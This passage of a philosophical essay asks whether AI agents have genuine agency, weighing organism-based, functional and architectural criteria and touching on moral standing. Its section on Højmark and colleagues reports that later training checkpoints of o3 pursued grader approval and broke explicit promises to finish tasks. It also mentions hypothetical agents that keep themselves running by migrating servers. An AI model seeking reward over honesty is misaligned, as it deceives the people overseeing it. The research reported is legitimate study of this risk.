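3. Defining them requires knowing what matters. To find that out by searching, the algorithm would need another set of defined possibilities, and so on without end.
4. Organisms do find out what matters. They can because they have goals of their own, which come from the need to stay alive.
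5. So an algorithm can imitate parts of what organisms do, but cannot do it.

A bacterium does not find out what matters by searching either, which is a problem for the third step. It has receptors for certain sugars and poisons because selection favoured bacteria that had them. Those receptors are in place before the bacterium meets its first sugar molecule, and they stop the regress. Training might stop the regress for a language model in the same way, by giving the model weights that make some features of a request count for more than others.

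Jaeger and colleagues can answer that sugar matters to the bacterium because it would starve without it, whereas nothing is good or bad for the model. They may be right, but then the argument depends mostly on its fourth step, about having goals of one's own, and the regress adds little to what Jaeger had already said about self-making.

Their further reason is that an organism's goals, possible actions and surrounding opportunities all shape one another, so nobody can specify any one of them first. This circularity is not obviously beyond a computer. In an earlier paper, Jaeger grants that some programs that can rewrite their own rules reproduce the circular dynamics of self-making. Jaeger still maintains that any such simulation must be incomplete, but theorists dispute the mathematical arguments for this.

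### Simulations, robots and programs that keep running

Jaeger and colleagues think that simulating an agent does not produce one, just as simulating a storm makes nobody wet. Some simulations do reproduce what they simulate, though, such as a program that simulates a chess player and thereby plays chess. Jaeger and colleagues correctly stress that a process is not a computation just because a computer can simulate it, but a defender of AI agency need not claim that cells compute. It would be enough if whatever makes a cell an agent were a functional property, one that depends on how a system is organised and could therefore occur in a computer too.

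In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Dung argues that agency can arise in more than one kind of material. Otherwise, Dung says, an AI system that matched a human being in all its behaviour and functions would still not be an agent, which seems implausible. This does not refute Jaeger, who would say that present computers cannot match an organism's functions because they cannot make themselves. Dung also admits to a practical reason for assuming that artificial agency is possible, which is that a concept that excluded every AI system could not be used to compare them. Dung accepts that research might still show that agency depends on biology.

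Another reply is to give the program a body. Jaeger rejects this for ordinary robots because their software did not make their motors. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes machines that also monitor and regulate their own internal condition, as animals regulate temperature and blood sugar, and that judge events by their effect on that condition. The proposal partly matches Jaeger's view, since it requires an agent to produce its own identity as well as sense and move. A robot that regulated its temperature and charge would meet only part of that requirement. One that grew its own replacement parts would come much closer, but Jaeger thinks available materials are nowhere near flexible enough for this.

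An AI agent might also keep itself running by checking its storage for errors and moving to another server when one failed. Ren and colleagues describe agents that rewrite their own scaffold, meaning their instructions, tools and control logic. The activity that the scaffold directs can therefore produce parts of the scaffold, which is a limited resemblance to organisational closure. But the agent would depend on chips and electricity that it did nothing to produce. Its files also do not decay as a cell's proteins do, and making backups would further reduce its need to act to survive.

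### Behaviour and architecture together

Several philosophers and engineers take positions between Jaeger's and the view that a working AI agent is obviously an agent. In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), the philosopher Hong Yu Wong distinguishes two questions that people tend to conflate. The first is whether a particular movement was an action or merely happened to somebody, as when a doctor's hammer makes a knee jerk. The second is whether the thing that moved can act at all. Philosophers have concentrated on the first question because they took for granted that people can act, but it is in doubt whether AI systems can.

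Wong compares two ways of investigating that capacity. A physiologist would look for the inner organisation that agency requires, and a field biologist would watch what the system does. The physiologist may wrongly insist on the organisation found in familiar agents, while the field biologist may see agency everywhere. Wong therefore wants both kinds of evidence and thinks people would withdraw a judgement based on behaviour if they found no plausible inner basis for it.

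This approach left Wong unsure about ChatGPT. In one experiment Wong cites, people chatting by text judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human 67% of the time. ChatGPT's training with rewards also suggested that it had goals in some sense. But language models did poorly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, which suggested that they lacked the skills that normally underlie intelligent conversation.

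That part of the doubt no longer applies. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the test, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% on the original puzzles when allowed a very large amount of computing power. Wong's other reason for caution still partly holds, because nobody can yet explain in detail how a large model's structure produces its abilities.

### Five dimensions of agency

Dung replaces the question of whether something is an agent with a profile along five dimensions. Goal-directedness is the basic one, and Dung understands it much as Dennett would. Autonomy means functioning without anyone's intervention, and efficacy means affecting the world without anyone's help. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to the value of intermediate steps. Intentionality means acting for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough for this that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons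 and revise them.

Dung mostly had chatbots without tools in mind. Applying the same dimensions to present AI agents gives a different profile:

| Dimension | Chatbot without tools | AI agent with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: the goal of predicting text | Higher: it keeps to a task despite obstacles |
| Autonomy | Does nothing without a prompt | Can work for hours after one request |
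| Efficacy | Produces text that people may act on | Edits files and sends messages itself |
| Planning | Mostly within one conversation | Can carry a written plan into later sessions |
| Intentionality | Doubtful | Less doubtful, but still open |

Most of the improvement comes from the tools, the memory and the loop, which is a reason to assess the whole system and not just the model. The profile also depends on what a company permits the agent to do. If a person must approve every change to the website, the agent's efficacy falls, although nothing inside it has changed. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome similarly score low on efficacy, because they can communicate only with their eyes.

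Another recent definition seems less useful. *Active Inference* (2026) counts an AI system as an agent only if an observer can explain its actions by its mental states and its understanding of the world. This seems too strict, because a person whose motives baffle everyone who knows her is still acting, though a system that met the condition would be easier to supervise.

### When things are up to a system

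Dung sets a low threshold, counting anything minimally goal-directed as an agent to some degree. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) set a higher one in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, saying that some things must be "up to" an agent. For example, it is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that what is up to an agent always depends on what it has learned and done, the actions available to it and its surroundings, and that its actions in turn change all of these. An agent must also develop new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. Some octopuses, for example, have learned that they catch more prey when they hunt alongside certain fish, and might then start looking for those fish. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think single-celled organisms fail the test because their responses depend on what kind of organism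 they are, not on individual experience. Their view is nearly the opposite of Jaeger's, which is that every bacterium is an agent and no program is.

In 2024 van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models were not yet agents, because people prepared them for particular tasks and prescribed what they should learn. Two experimental systems seemed promising. One was a simulated town whose characters had their own memories and made plans. There was a good case for calling these characters agents within the simulation. The other, Coscientist, used a language model to search the web and carry out chemical reactions in a real laboratory. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggested combining the two designs.

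Current AI agents with lasting memory and tools are roughly that combination. The agent in *The Memory Trap* certainly had an individual history that affected what it did. The effect was a fault, but people also apply lessons from one situation to another where they don't fit. But the agent acquired a harsher way of doing the task somebody had set, which is hardly a new goal. A clearer case would be an agent that, after repairing many slow websites, began looking for others without being asked.

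### Does the scaffolding count?

Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) argue in *Critique of Agent Model* that the source of a system's abilities matters more than what it can do. They call a system "agentic" if its competence comes from workflows that engineers built around it, and "agentive" if its abilities arise from within. They argue that genuine agency requires internal structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning, and that learning should continue after release. In a passage that Downes (2026) quotes, the system updates its own weights from what happens in use and from imagined events in its own model of the world.

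By this standard, most current AI agents only imitate agency, because their weights stay fixed and a scaffold supplies their memory. But people also rely on calendars and notebooks, and a surgeon who works from a checklist is still an agent. The result also depends on what counts as part of the agent. Ren and colleagues include the scaffold, so on their definition the agent's memory is already internal.

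Xing and colleagues could avoid this problem by distinguishing what a system has learned from what engineers have written for it. An experimenter could give a model an empty folder and a long task. If the model set up its own notes, plan and checks, and these improved its results, much of the scaffolding would come from the system itself. The distinction would then depend more on how the scaffolding came about than on where it sits. It would also raise the question of what learning in training consists of.

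### Does training count as selection?

Language models learn in two main ways, pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the second is more like selection. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This is closer to correction than to selection because no rival versions compete. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely.

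Reinforcement learning is more like the conditioning of an animal than the evolution of a species, because it changes one model and no population reproduces. Dretske accepted that conditioning gives behaviour a function, so reinforcement learning may do so too. If it does, an AI agent's habit of testing its code has a selected function.

As with the robot that hides dirt under a rug, one can object that training does not favour what benefits the system. A high score does not sustain or protect a model, and training alters the weights whether the score is high or low. So someone can accept that training is a kind of selection and still agree with Shea that current AI systems have no purposes of their own.

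It can also be unclear what training selected for. A program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. For an AI agent that writes software, the correct answer is usually also the one the grader approves, so training could favour the pursuit of either. The frog that snaps at small dark things raises the same problem, but researchers can give a language model tasks where the correct answer and the approved answer differ, and see which one it pursues.

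### A test for an acquired goal

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. The main test works as follows:

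1. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and other documents about an imaginary state of affairs. In it, the grader prefers one harmless coding style, such as double quotation marks, and the users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each style appears.

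The documents describe only what the grader and the others prefer, because if they described AI models using a style, the copies might imitate those models. It also matters that the two sides disagree. When earlier documents gave only one side's preference, models sometimes inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

For a style f, let R₁ be how often it appears when the grader prefers it and the others do not, and R₂ how often it appears when the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

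Δ = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive Δ means that the model favours what the grader prefers. A model that always used double quotation marks would score about zero, because swapping the preferences would not change its output. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models that they had trained to satisfy the grader, the users and OpenAI's leaders respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whose preferences each model had learned to satisfy.

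Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, averaged over 14 sets of coding tests. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leaders, or between either group and a fictional European law, the results changed little during training. So the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences.

In another experiment, the choice was between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing tasks and leaders who value honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who value finishing tasks.

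| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken the promise at nearly the same high rate before it received any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards finishing had little effect. Its behaviour changed a great deal when it was told that the grader rewards honesty. It often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning.

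The researchers moved the apparent target, as one might move the light that a particle follows, and the model's behaviour changed accordingly. This is better evidence of an acquired goal than success at the tasks would be. OpenAI supplied the grader but did not intend the model to pursue the grader's approval over honesty, which suggests that an AI system's goals are not always the ones its makers gave it.

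The result also bears on Kenton and colleagues' definition, under which an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Training on new documents alters the weights, which could count as rebuilding the system, but here it was more like informing it, because the documents only described what each side prefers and the late version applied this to tasks.

Højmark and colleagues do not claim that their models value reward for its own sake. Their measure does not distinguish this from pleasing the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding later changes to the model. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation, so a system might seek approval when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. The result concerns versions without safety training, so it does not show how strong the tendency is in the models that companies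 release.

Looking inside the model can add to such evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic which found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation was therefore one of the causes of the model's behaviour and not just an observer's way of describing it.

### Verdicts by criterion

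The table applies the criteria to an AI agent with fixed weights, tools and a memory that it can rewrite.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook definition | Agent | It receives inputs and acts through tools |
| Best prediction | Agent, on many tasks | Its task predicts its steps far more easily than its weights do |
| Changes its policy when its actions have different effects | Agent, at least within a run | If a command stops working, it tries another |
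| Kagan and colleagues' classes | Class III, but only Class II without the memory | What it writes changes how it later responds |
| Models actions not taken | Probably an agent | It can compare plans, though the comparison may not guide the choice |
| Organisational closure | Imitation | It does not make or repair its chips |
| Precariousness | Imitation | Its files last without any activity |
| Selected function | Agent, if training counts | Training kept behaviour that scored well |
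| Purposes of its own, for Shea | Imitation, for now | Its purposes come from outside |
| New goals from its own history | Borderline | Its past affects it, but clear new goals are rare |
| Internal structures, for Xing and colleagues | Imitation | Engineers built much of what it relies on |

The system's class in Kagan and colleagues' scheme depends on whether the notes are part of the system or part of its input. If they are input, the weights respond to them by a fixed rule, and the system stays in Class II. If they are part of the system, its responses change how it treats the next request, as Class III requires. Reaching Class III is necessary for agency but would not by itself make the system an agent.

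### Moral standing

None of these verdicts would show that an AI agent can feel anything. Dung defines all five dimensions without mentioning consciousness, so the definitions allow a system to score highly on all of them without having experiences. If only things that can suffer can be wronged, then showing that an AI system is an agent does not settle whether people can wrong it.

One could instead hold that frustrating a system's goals harms it even if it feels nothing. Agency would then matter directly, but much would depend on which criterion the system met. Chess programs can also meet the criteria that AI agents meet most easily, and hardly anybody thinks that beating a chess program wrongs it. A system that had to keep working to stay in existence would have a stronger claim to moral consideration, because it would have something to lose.

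AI agents could have moral standing even if they only imitate agency. Newborn babies matter morally although they plan nothing, and an AI system that could suffer would matter too, even if it never pursued a goal.

If AI agents had moral standing, people would still have to decide what it belonged to, such as a single run of the model or the model's weights. Ending a conversation might destroy something with moral standing if it belonged to the run, but nothing would be lost if it belonged to the weights and a copy of them remained.

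Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil expect that if language models were agents like people, society could give them responsibilities and leave them unsupervised, whereas merely agent-like systems need fail-safes. But agents can be untrustworthy, as swindlers are. The late version of o3 broke its promise far more often when the grader seemed to reward doing so. Evidence that a system pursues a goal its makers did not intend is a reason to keep the fail-safes.
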